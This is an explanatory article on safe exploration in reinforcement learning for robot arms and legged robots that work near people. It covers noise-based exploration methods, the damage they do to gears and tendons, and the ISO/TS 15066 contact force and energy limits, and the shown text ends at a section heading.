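# Safety constraints on exploration in physical robots that work near people

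## How robots learn by trying actions, and what it means to share a workspace

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing harm while it learns. A program learning to play a video game loses points on a bad trial, but a robot arm can bend its gripper or strike someone standing nearby.

Suppose a robot arm with six motorised joints is at the edge of a workbench. It has to pick up metal parts on the left and put them in a tray on the right. A worker on the far side of the bench empties the tray and sometimes reaches across for a tool. The engineers want the arm to find a path by practising, so they have not programmed one.

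### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves from the results of its own actions instead of from a set of correct answers. The arm repeats the same cycle, say ten times a second. Its controller reads the *state*, meaning the joint angles and speeds, the position of the part and, if the cameras detect them, the position of the worker's hands. From the state it computes an *action*, here six numbers between −1 and 1, each setting one joint's speed as a fraction of the maximum allowed in either direction. The motors carry out the action and the state changes. The controller then receives a *reward*, a number that the engineers have defined, such as 1 when a part lands in the tray and 0 at every other step.

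The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the part reaches the tray, the arm drops it, or time runs out.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, explains that a learner may see only part of the state, and that its environment may change even when the learner does nothing. At the workbench, the worker causes both problems. The robot's arm can hide the worker's hand from a camera, and the worker moves whether or not the arm does.

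A learner needs some way of comparing whole episodes, and for this it adds up rewards. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the discounted *return*:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a delivery after 50 steps (five seconds) is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and one after 100 steps is worth about 0.37. A faster arm therefore scores higher. As *RL Basics*, a set of Stanford notes, explains, a γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end, as long as the individual rewards are bounded.

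Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Unless the engineers add a term for the worker's safety, an episode in which the arm sweeps past the worker's wrist at full speed gets the same return as an equally quick one in which the arm keeps well clear.

### Why the arm has to explore

Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn from the results. A robot arm that never explored would keep repeating the first route that worked, perhaps a long detour over a box, because it would have no data on shorter routes.

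A robot also lacks data about which actions are dangerous. Many algorithms are "model-free", meaning they learn directly from experience without building a model that predicts what an action will do. A robot using such an algorithm cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one, as *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) points out.

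The algorithm TD3, which *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced, shows how the process works in detail. TD3 trains a policy network alongside two "critic" networks, each of which estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. One round of learning goes like this:

1. The robot takes an action, and the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
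2. The program draws a batch of 100 stored steps at random.
3. It moves both critics' estimates towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, using whichever critic gives the lower value.
4. On every second round, it adjusts the policy towards actions that one of the critics rates more highly.

The critics' accuracy depends on the stored steps. OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, the documentation for a public version of TD3, describes a common failure of TD3's predecessor, DDPG, in which the critic overestimated the value of some actions and the policy then exploited the errors. TD3 reduces this problem by taking the lower of two estimates, but does not eliminate it. A physical arm can therefore move violently even without random exploration, because the policy may select an action that a critic has overrated and the arm has never taken.

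### Random actions and Gaussian noise

Learners of this kind usually explore in two ways, one after the other.

At the start of training, the program ignores the policy and picks actions at random, with every value in the allowed range equally likely. One joint might turn at 80% of its top speed for a tenth of a second and then at 40% in the opposite direction. The TD3 experiments used random actions for the first 10,000 steps on two tasks and the first 1,000 on the others, so that the results would not depend on the policy network's arbitrary starting values. OpenAI's version also defaults to 10,000, and *OffCon$^3$* (2021), which compares TD3 with another common algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, uses the same number. For an arm that takes ten actions a second, 10,000 steps is about 17 minutes of random movement.

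After that the policy takes over, and the program adds *action noise* to its output:

a = μ(s) + ε

In state s, the policy chooses the action μ(s). The program adds noise, ε, which is a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of the noise, and the TD3 experiments set it to 0.1. If the result falls outside the allowed range, the program replaces it with the nearest allowed value.

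For the arm at the workbench, a σ of 0.1 is a tenth of each joint's top speed. About two draws in three fall within that amount, and roughly one in twenty is more than twice as large. Since each of the six joints gets its own draw, at least one of them gets an error of more than a fifth of its top speed on about one step in four. The draws are also independent between steps. The TD3 researchers tried a smoother kind of noise, in which each value depends on the one before, and found that it offered no advantage in simulation. That finding may not carry over to hardware. Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016), who worked with a tracked search-and-rescue robot, warned in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* that some learning trials can endanger a machine and wear it out quickly.

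In Soft Actor-Critic, the network outputs the width of the bell curve as well as its centre, so the amount of noise changes with the state and during training. With either algorithm, researchers normally switch the noise off when they test the result, so a smooth demonstration by a trained arm is poor evidence of how the arm moved while it was learning.

Exploration is *unconstrained* if the program sends every proposed action to the motors without checking whether it could endanger people. TD3, as published, explores this way. It only keeps each action within an allowed range, which does not depend on where people are.

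Training takes a long time by the standards of physical work. The TD3 experiments ran for one million steps per task. OpenAI's default is 400,000 steps with at most 1,000 per episode, or at least 400 episodes. If each attempt at the workbench lasted 20 seconds, or 200 steps, a million steps would mean 5,000 attempts and about 28 hours of continuous motion, not counting the time someone spends putting parts back. The TD3 experiments used simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a simple two-link arm, so their figures indicate only the scale of training. The number of steps a real arm needs depends heavily on the task and on how much the policy has learned before it reaches the hardware.

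### Fences, shared space and collaboration

Whether this movement endangers anyone depends on where people are while it happens. SICK, a maker of industrial sensors, classifies robot installations by whether the person and the robot use the same space and whether they do so at the same time. Three arrangements matter most for the arm at the workbench.

The traditional safeguard is a fence. The worker stays outside while the arm runs, and opening the gate stops the arm. An arm that explores behind a fence can still damage itself, the parts and the table.

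In another arrangement, the worker and the arm share the table but take turns. The arm stops when the worker reaches in and resumes when the worker has left. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, calls one version of this "monitored standstill," in which the motors stay powered and the control system continuously checks that the arm is not moving.

Finally, the worker and the arm can move over the same table at the same time. People usually picture this when they hear "collaborative robot", though sources use the related terms differently. SICK uses "cooperation" for taking turns, while *Collaborative Robots*, an infographic from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, uses it for simultaneous work on a shared task. A *collaborative application* is an installation designed and checked so that people can work within the robot's reach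 while it runs. The term covers the tool, the workpiece and the table layout as well as the arm. Since 2025, the main international standard has applied the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot.

Two safety modes allow a person and a robot to move in the same area at once:

- *Speed and separation monitoring* uses sensors to track the distance between them, and slows or stops the robot so that it is never moving when the person can reach it. The distance required depends on how fast both are moving, how quickly the robot can brake and how accurate the sensors are.
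- *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it below limits set for each part of the body. Since the robot often has to touch the person before it can detect the contact and stop, EU-OSHA restricts this mode to specially designed machines with soft surfaces and no sharp edges.

Robots built for collaborative use are a growing minority. The International Federation of Robotics counted 57,040 new ones in 2023, or 10.5% of the industrial robot market. Their share in 2019 was about 4.8%, according to the federation's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020). Many do not work closely with anyone. According to the same paper, the most common arrangement was a shared workspace in which the robot and the employee completed their tasks in sequence.

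That paper described robots that adjust to a worker's movements in real time as the most technically demanding kind. Their motion is not fully predictable, so the installer has to be sure that everything the robot might do is safe, not just its usual path. This is harder with an arm that explores, because its movements are deliberately unpredictable.

### Where the research problem came from

Researchers were working on safe exploration well before the current generation of learning robots. In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández traced one line of work back to 1994, when Matthias Heger proposed judging a policy by its worst outcome instead of its average. They wrote that most ordinary exploration methods were "blind to the risk of actions". They divided the field into methods that changed the quantity the learner maximises, for instance by penalising risk, and methods that left that quantity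 alone but changed how the learner explores, by giving it prior knowledge, a teacher or a measure of risk.

Many of the early examples involved helicopters, which a single bad action can destroy. The survey describes the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. It began with several neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, so it did not have to crash in order to learn to fly.

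*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought safe exploration to a wider audience by listing it among a handful of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper called it "arguably the most studied" of these problems. It argued that engineers can often rely on a hard-coded rule, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, which becomes less likely as the tasks and surroundings grow more complex. The paper also warned that a system that explores by following a consistent plan over a long period might do more harm than one that acts at random.

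It also outlined several ways forward, including practice in simulation, learning from demonstrations, free exploration inside a region known to be safe, and human approval of risky actions. Human approval could be impractical if a learner tries too many actions, or tries them too quickly, for a person to judge each one. The arm at the workbench takes ten actions a second, which is far too fast for a person to review.

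When Gu and colleagues reviewed safe reinforcement learning for robots in 2023, they found that most of the methods they covered did not consider human–robot interaction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) noted that unpredictable human behaviour often complicates autonomous exploration. Recent work on safe exploration includes the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

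## What random exploration does to the robot

Random exploration can damage the arm at the workbench even when nobody is near it. Action noise changes the command to every joint at every step, and the motors, gears and links have to absorb each change. In the workshop talk *Exploration in Continuous Control RL*, Raffin (2026) said that drawing new noise at every step is effective in simulation but "dangerous for real robots" because it makes them shake.

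### Why the robot shakes but does not get far

Suppose the policy's output for one joint is zero speed, and the noise again has a σ of 0.1. With the noise added, the commanded speed might be 12% of top speed in one direction, then 7% in the other, then 3% in the first direction again. Each change in command is the difference between two independent draws, so the typical change is √2 × 0.1, or about 14% of top speed. The motor has to speed up and brake like this ten times a second. This causes high *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which an onlooker sees as shaking.

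Most of this effort cancels out. If the joint's top speed is v and a step lasts Δt seconds, one typical push moves the joint by σvΔt. If n such pushes all went the same way, they would move it by nσvΔt. Independent pushes go both ways, and because only their variances add up, the typical distance after n steps is

√n · σvΔt

For a joint with a top speed of 180 degrees per second, 100 pushes in the same direction would cover 180 degrees in ten seconds, while 100 pushes in independently chosen random directions would typically leave it about 18 degrees from where it started.

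Independent noise moves the robot less when control is faster. With f commands per second over T seconds, the typical distance is σv√(T/f). Going from 10 commands a second to 1,000 cuts the distance by a factor of ten, and the motor has to handle a hundred times as many changes. Inertia reduces the movement further because a heavy arm acts as a low-pass filter, following slow changes in its commands and smoothing out fast ones. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) lists this among the main drawbacks of independent noise on real machines, along with motor wear.

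Random exploration also makes the data harder to learn from. *Generalized Exploration in Policy Search* (van Hoof, Tanneberg and Peters, 2017) points out that real robots have delays and "stiction", friction that holds a joint still until the force on it is large enough. Both make it hard to measure what a brief push did. The outcome of a long episode also depends on hundreds of separate random draws, so returns vary widely and the learner needs more episodes to tell a good action from a lucky one.

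### Damage to gears, tendons and legs

Random exploration damages gears because their teeth have a small gap between them, called backlash. When the torque reverses, the teeth separate, cross the gap and strike each other on the other side.

*Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013) analysed this process in Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology. Meijdam's model treated each impact as using up a fraction of the gear's fatigue life and predicted failure when the fractions added up to one. Before training, Leo's learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), produced the same sort of rapid, random motion without adding Gaussian noise. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) cited Meijdam's thesis as finding that Leo's gearboxes could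 withstand only five minutes of learning from scratch. Leo could learn to walk if it first observed a preprogrammed controller and then improved on what it had observed.

Some of the stress is unavoidable, since a robot has to load its joints to walk and has to enter some harmful states before it can learn to avoid them. Meijdam argued that the high-frequency random motion was not essential and tested five ways of reducing it. Methods that made the gears last longer generally made the robot learn less well. The two exceptions were a low-pass filter and PADA, a rule that makes each action depend on the previous one. These two could raise Leo's mean time between failures by a factor of 108, though this is a prediction based on a simulated robot and a fatigue model.

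The clearest case on hardware involved David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. Raffin, Kober and Stulp wanted a policy to learn to move David's flexible neck to a given position and orientation by adjusting the forces in its four tendons 30 times a second. Under limits set beforehand, a single action could change a tendon's force by at most 5 newtons, and the controller kept every force between 10 and 40 newtons. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

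The first training runs on the tendon-driven neck used ordinary independent noise and had to be stopped early. The rapid changes in the commands were damaging the tendons, which rub against bearings, and would eventually have broken them. The force limits did not prevent this because they restricted how hard a tendon pulled and how much the pull could change in one step, but not how often it reversed. A tendon that slides back and forth over a bearing 30 times a second can wear through even if its pull never exceeds 40 newtons. Two smoother methods of exploration each completed two hours of training on the same neck, which makes this the closest to a controlled comparison among the hardware cases.

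More recent robots have had similar trouble. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram, four-legged robot that the team built to survive learning from scratch. During development, a hip cover fractured, leg housings and the outer shell cracked, plastic gears wore down and the feet wore through. A leg also broke during a learning run, although a missing screw may have contributed. The team repaired it within ten minutes. They attributed most of the failures to impacts with the ground, loads on the joints and accumulated stress in the printed parts. Ordinary walking also causes these, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from exploration.

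As simple countermeasures, Lupu and colleagues chose large motors for the robot's size and a geometry that kept the legs from hitting the body or one another. They also cut the opening phase of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, and the robot learned about as well. The cheaper version of the robot had weaker motors, which repeatedly gave overheating warnings. These motors were rated for 0.28 newton-metres of continuous torque, but the knee needed about 0.54. The researchers warned that protecting more complex robots could take substantially more effort.

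A robot can explore for days before it breaks down, so a breakdown is not always evidence against exploration. In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024), a hardware failure ended training after 7.25 days of total activity. The robot chose among whole sweeping movements instead of jittering at every step, which may be partly why it lasted so long. Robots can also survive falls with little damage. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that a light two-legged robot without arms fell 38 times on surfaces including concrete, and the only damage was two failures caused by loose screws and glue.

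### Filters and state-dependent exploration

To compare remedies, engineers need a measure of how abruptly the commands change. Raffin and colleagues defined a *continuity cost*:

C = 100 × E[((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) / Δmax)²]

Here aₜ is the action at step t, Δmax is the largest possible change between two actions, and E is the average over time. A constant command scores 0, and one that jumps between its limits at every step scores 100. For the arm at the workbench, whose actions run from −1 to 1, the opening phase of uniformly random actions would score about 17. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.1 around a constant command would score 0.5. The researchers used this score during training as a stand-in for wear, which they did not measure directly.

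The most obvious remedy is a low-pass filter between the policy and the motors, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. The researchers used one on David that cut off changes faster than about two per second. The tendons survived, and the trained policy was accurate to within 2 millimetres on average, but it was jittery. On a test trajectory, its output changed by an average of 0.38 degrees between steps, compared with 0.16 for a conventional controller based on a physical model of the neck. A filter also delays every command, and its output depends on earlier actions that the policy may not be able to observe.

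*State-dependent exploration* smooths the noise itself. Rückstieß and colleagues had proposed it in 2008, and Raffin and colleagues adapted it to modern algorithms as generalised state-dependent exploration, or gSDE. Instead of drawing a new random number at every step, the program draws a random *function* and uses it for a while:

a = μ(s) + θ·z(s),  θ ~ N(0, σ²)

The policy chooses μ(s) as before. The term z(s) is a list of numbers that summarises the state, taken from the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, and θ is a table of random weights. The same state produces the same deviation until the program draws new weights. A moving arm passes through similar states one after another, so the deviation changes gradually.

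The program redraws θ every n steps. If n = 1, this is equivalent to independent noise, and the robot shakes again. If n is the length of the episode, the motion is smooth, but the robot tries only one kind of deviation per episode.

Raffin and colleagues used the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm to test several settings on four simulated walking and running robots. The table shows the average return over ten runs of a million steps each, then the continuity cost during training. In Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, each random value stays close to the one before while drifting back towards zero. Parameter noise changes the weights of the policy network instead of its output.

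| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
| Independent Gaussian | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |
| Parameter noise | 2,834 / 2.9 | 3,294 / 2.1 | 1,685 / 2.2 | 2,294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, new weights every 8 steps | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
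| gSDE, every 64 steps | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |
| gSDE, once per episode | 2,741 / 3.1 | 3,044 / 2.6 | 2,503 / 1.8 | 2,267 / 2.2 |

Redrawing the weights every eight steps cut the continuity cost by 15% to a third compared with independent noise. The return was higher on three of the four tasks, though some of the differences in return were small relative to the variation between runs. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was smoother still, but learning was worse with it on all four tasks. Even with no noise, the continuity cost was about 40% to 55% of its level with independent noise, partly because walking requires the commands to keep changing.

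On David, gSDE produced a policy about as accurate as the filtered one, with roughly half the jitter (0.20 degrees per step). The researchers also used it, without a simulator or filter, to train an elastic four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours and a radio-controlled car to drive round a track in under half an hour.

One weakness is the moment when the weights change, since the deviation can jump. Van Hoof and colleagues had already warned that sudden switches of this kind might wear a robot out, and proposed changing the weights a little at every step:

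θₜ₊₁ = wθ′ + (1 − w)θₜ

Here θ′ is a fresh random draw and w sets how much of it to mix in. At w = 1 the weights are drawn independently at every step, and at w = 0 they stay fixed for the whole episode. Mixing would normally shrink the noise, so the method keeps the overall spread constant by giving θ′ a variance 2/w − 1 times the normal one. In tests on four dynamical systems, intermediate values of w could produce faster learning and better final policies than either extreme.

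### Coloured noise

Another remedy keeps the ordinary formula, μ(s) plus noise, but changes the order in which large and small values arrive. Any sequence of random numbers is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and its power spectrum S(f) gives the strength of the mixture at each frequency f. In *coloured noise*, the spectrum follows a power law:

S(f) ∝ f^(−β)

With β = 0 (white noise, the usual independent kind), all frequencies have equal power. With β = 1 (pink noise), doubling the frequency halves the power, and with β = 2 (red noise), it cuts the power to a quarter. Slow oscillations therefore dominate pink and red noise, so successive pushes tend to go the same way.

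To generate colored noise, a program draws a long block of white noise, splits it into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies the component at each frequency f by f^(−β/2), and transforms the result back. It then rescales the block so that its values have the same spread as the original white noise. Each joint gets its own block.

*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise outperformed white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of simulated tasks, and recommended it as the default. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) tested raising β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, a pattern taken from videos of babies' movements. Across 12 simulated environments, this schedule beat white noise in 56% of paired runs, and was the only one to beat it significantly more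 often than chance. Red noise was among the worst.

*Fade to...Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), a later and larger study, reached a different conclusion about red noise. It tested gSDE and 49 noise schedules, which covered every combination of starting and finishing colour from seven values of β between 0 and 2. In three of the tasks, a simulated Fetch arm had to move its gripper to a target, push a block, or pick up and place a block. In the fourth, a simulated robot hand had to rotate a block in its palm. The study ran each method 30 times on each task, for a total of 6,000 training runs.

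They measured jerk from the commands:

j = average of (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

The expression in brackets is the change in the command's rate of change. It corresponds to physical jerk for the Fetch arm, whose actions are small displacements of the gripper, and is closer to acceleration for the hand, whose actions are target positions.

The table gives results averaged over the four tasks. The learning and final scores are differences from white noise, in units of the standard deviation across white-noise runs. The jerk ratio is the jerk during training divided by the jerk with white noise.

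| Exploration | Learning efficiency | Final performance | Jerk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pink | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Red | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| White fading to red | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Pink fading to red | +0.29 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Red fading to white | +0.32 | +0.06 | 0.57 |
| gSDE | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.44 |

The noise colour at the end of training had no significant effect on learning, but finishing with red instead of white reduced jerk by 40% to 51%, depending on the task. López and Cruz recommended schedules that shift towards red. Constant red noise produced the smoothest motion, and they suggested that it did better than in earlier work because their episodes lasted only 50 to 100 steps, so the arm had to cover distance quickly. Pink noise may still be better for longer tasks.

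Most of the benefit to learning came from the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target. On the pick-and-place task, 15 of the 48 coloured schedules learned significantly more slowly than white noise, possibly because correlated noise can hold the gripper open or shut for long periods.

The poor result for gSDE counts against one setting more than against the method itself. López and Cruz redrew its weights only once per episode. Raffin and colleagues had found that the redrawing interval mattered more than their other changes, and they got their best returns on three of four tasks by redrawing every eight steps.

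All of these results come from simulation, and the jerk figures were calculated from commands, not from the motion of a physical arm. Every run also began with 1,000 uniformly random actions before the coloured noise started. On the workbench arm, that would mean 100 seconds of the roughest motion, regardless of which noise colour followed.

### Gentler motion reaches further

López and Cruz also drove the Fetch arm with noise alone, using an untrained policy, for 100 episodes of 50 steps per noise colour. Jerk was about 19 times lower with red noise (0.12) than with white (2.35). Because the measure squares each change, the typical change was a little over four times smaller. During training, the reduction in the squared measure was only about threefold, because the policy's own movements add to the jerk and Soft Actor-Critic gradually reduces its noise.

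In the same test, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. The gripper travelled further with pink and red noise because successive pushes no longer cancelled out. Coloured noise is meant to help learning in this way, since a gripper that travels further finds more of the places where a reward might be. But if a worker's hand rests 40 centimetres from the gripper, an arm that would usually have trembled without reaching the hand under white noise may now sweep smoothly into it.

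The same conflict appeared with Leo. When Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared ways of exploring, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise gave the highest return and the most falls. PADA drastically reduced gear fatigue, but the robot again fell often. One of four new methods they designed, which used time-correlated noise, produced less fatigue, fewer falls and a higher return than ordinary occasional random actions, so protecting the gears does not always mean more falls. But an engineer who chose a method by its continuity cost or jerk alone would miss the falls, because neither formula includes the robot's position, speed or distance from a person.

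## How hard a robot may touch a person

The harm from a collision depends mostly on the robot's speed, the mass behind the contact, the shape of the part that hits the person and where on the body it hits. For robots that may touch people, engineers usually start with the maximum force allowed on a body part and calculate a speed limit from it.

The best-known limits appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the derivation of these limits step by step and note that the 2025 edition of the standard for industrial robot installations adopted them unchanged.

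### From a force limit to a speed limit

Suppose the arm at the workbench swings into the worker's hand. The collision model replaces the arm with a block of mass m_R moving at speed v, the hand with a block of mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them with a spring of stiffness k. If the hand is moving too, v is their relative speed.

When the blocks meet, the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, which is the moment when both blocks are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is

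v* = m_R·v / (m_R + m_H)

At that moment the two blocks together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is stored in the spring:

½m_R·v² − ½(m_R + m_H)·v*² = ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to ½μv² gives a peak force of v√(μk). If F is the most the body part should have to take, the speed must satisfy

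v ≤ F / √(μk)

Earlier derivations assumed that the collision was fully inelastic, so that the robot and the hand moved together afterwards. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before the hand can bounce off.

The robot's mass in the formula should be its *reflected mass*, the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of a collision. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) calculated a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms for a Schunk arm in one posture. For a person's hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 280 newtons for brief contact, roughly the weight of a 28-kilogram object. These figures are quoted in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022)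 that shares the specification's name.

With these values the reduced mass μ is 0.53 kilograms, and the arm may hit the hand at up to 1.4 metres per second. If the hand is flat against the table and cannot move away, it behaves like an infinitely heavy block. μ then rises to the full 4.26 kilograms, and the permitted speed falls to 0.5 metres per second.

In the same model, the force peaks when the spring is shortest, (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds after contact, which is about 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 12 for the trapped one. Thumm and colleagues used a stopping routine that reacted to contact within 100 milliseconds, and the policy at the workbench chooses a new action only every 100 milliseconds. Neither could reduce this first peak. Stopping on contact mainly helps with the pressing that follows, so the arm must already be moving slowly enough when it touches the person.

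### Where the force limits come from

The force and pressure limits are based largely on one experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Other reference measurements came from earlier recommendations by German accident insurers.

Slow pressing does not reproduce a collision well, because a collision usually begins with a sharp peak in force. The specification calls the first half second of a contact *transient* and the sustained pressing after it *quasi-static*. Since tissue tolerates a brief load better than a long one, the specification doubles the measured limits for transient contact, except on the face, skull and forehead. The hand's transient limit of 280 newtons is therefore twice its quasi-static limit of 140. If a trapped hand had to stay within the lower limit,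 the permitted speed in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second.

The specification also adjusts the masses it assigns to body parts. An average man's forearm has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification uses 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with the forearm. It uses 75 kilograms for the thigh instead of about 10, because a standing person cannot pull a leg back from an impact, so the robot in effect hits the whole body.

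Zanella and colleagues applied the model to a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, at points throughout its workspace and in 20 directions of motion at each. With no tool attached and no risk of clamping, the average permitted speed was 2.2 metres per second for a hand, 1.5 for the chest and 0.22 for the face. A robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit has to use the limit for the face. If it also relies on the specification's rough estimate of its mass, its limit falls to about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. These speeds are at most 7% of what it could otherwise use near a hand.

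### Clamped or free, blunt or sharp

In *constrained* contact, the robot presses a body part against something else, such as the table or another part of the robot. In *unconstrained* contact, the body part can move away. The same motion could cause either kind of contact with the worker at the bench, depending on whether the worker's hand is above the table or resting on it.

Injury depends partly on the shape of what hits the person, because a smaller contact area concentrates the energy. The Mainz limits assume a blunt contact area of around a square centimetre. The specification advises designers to keep edges and corners away from people, but this is not always possible when a robot handles screwdrivers, circuit boards or cut metal, which can injure someone even if the gripper is padded.

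Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, studied what sharp objects do to a trapped hand by dropping weighted aluminium shapes onto pig claws, which resemble human fingers. The shapes were a wedge, a pointed corner (called an "edge" in the paper) and a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick. The falling mass ranged from 0.5 to 8 kilograms and the speed from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Above 1 metre per second, the sheet could damage bone with a falling mass of only 2.6 kilograms.

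The team then tested whether a robot could stay below the injury level. The robot drove a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and a circuit board at 0.2 metres per second into pig claws held against a wall. In 29 successful contacts, the objects often left marks but never broke the skin. The arm's posture kept its reflected mass below 2 kilograms, so the contacts involved less than 0.04 joules of energy.

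To study impacts on hands that are free to move, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues built a rig with two pendulums (*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, 2024). One carried a pig's foot, and the other, representing the robot, carried the same three shapes (an edge, a wedge and a sheet). The researchers ran 720 impacts with robot masses of about 3 to 9 kilograms. At speeds of up to 2 metres per second, the edge cut the skin in 54% of impacts when the pendulum carrying the foot had the mass of a hand and forearm, and in 63% when it had the mass of a whole arm. At up to 0.5 metres per second, the rates were 0% and 17%, and the wedge and sheet caused no cuts.

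Thumm and colleagues combined these results with the limits in a 2024 draft of the international standard to set the energy limits for SARA shield, software that slows a robot whenever it might touch someone with too much energy. The table gives their limits in joules for three of the five body parts they covered.

| Body part and contact | Blunt | Wedge | Edge | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, clamped | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
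| Hand, free | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Chest, clamped | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Chest, free | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Face, clamped | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Face, free | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The table's blunt limits mark the onset of pain in living people, while most of its sharp limits mark the point at which a dead pig's skin begins to break. This is why the energy limit for a free hand is four times as high for a wedge as for a blunt surface. A 2-joule blow from a wedge may leave the skin unbroken and still hurt a great deal. The clamped limits for sharp shapes are the same for every body part because Thumm and colleagues assumed that human skin everywhere behaves like the skin of a pig's claw.

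### How large the gap is between clamped and free contact

SARA shield lets a robot move faster when it can rule out clamping, so the size of the difference between clamping and unconstrained contact matters. Thumm and colleagues write in their introduction that safe *forces* are up to 20 times higher in unconstrained contact. Later, they cite the pendulum study and write that serious skin injuries occur at *impact velocities* 5 to 20 times higher.

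Neither figure appears in the text of that study. Kirschner and colleagues reported that the masses and velocities that caused injury were "more than double" those in the drop tests. They advised against comparing the forces, because the two rigs used sensors with different ranges and sampling rates.

The two descriptions are also not interchangeable. In the collision model, force is proportional to speed only while the masses and the stiffness stay the same, and clamping changes the effective mass of the hand. Energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot with 20 times the energy moves about 4.5 times as fast. For contact with a sharp shape, the limits in the table allow 8 to 40 times as much energy when the hand is free as when it is clamped. For a given robot mass, that is about three to six times the speed. There is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but "more than double"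 is the safest figure to quote for its size.

Most accidental contacts are glancing, and these seem to do less damage. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes another 1,080 pendulum impacts in which the shape struck at an angle and slid along the skin. The probability of injury was 11% at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees, and a comparison with the earlier tests suggested head-on impacts were worse still. The edge broke the skin at energies as low as 0.78 joules. This was close to the lowest energy tested, and the researchers said gentler tests were needed to find where injuries begin.

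### What a slow arm carries

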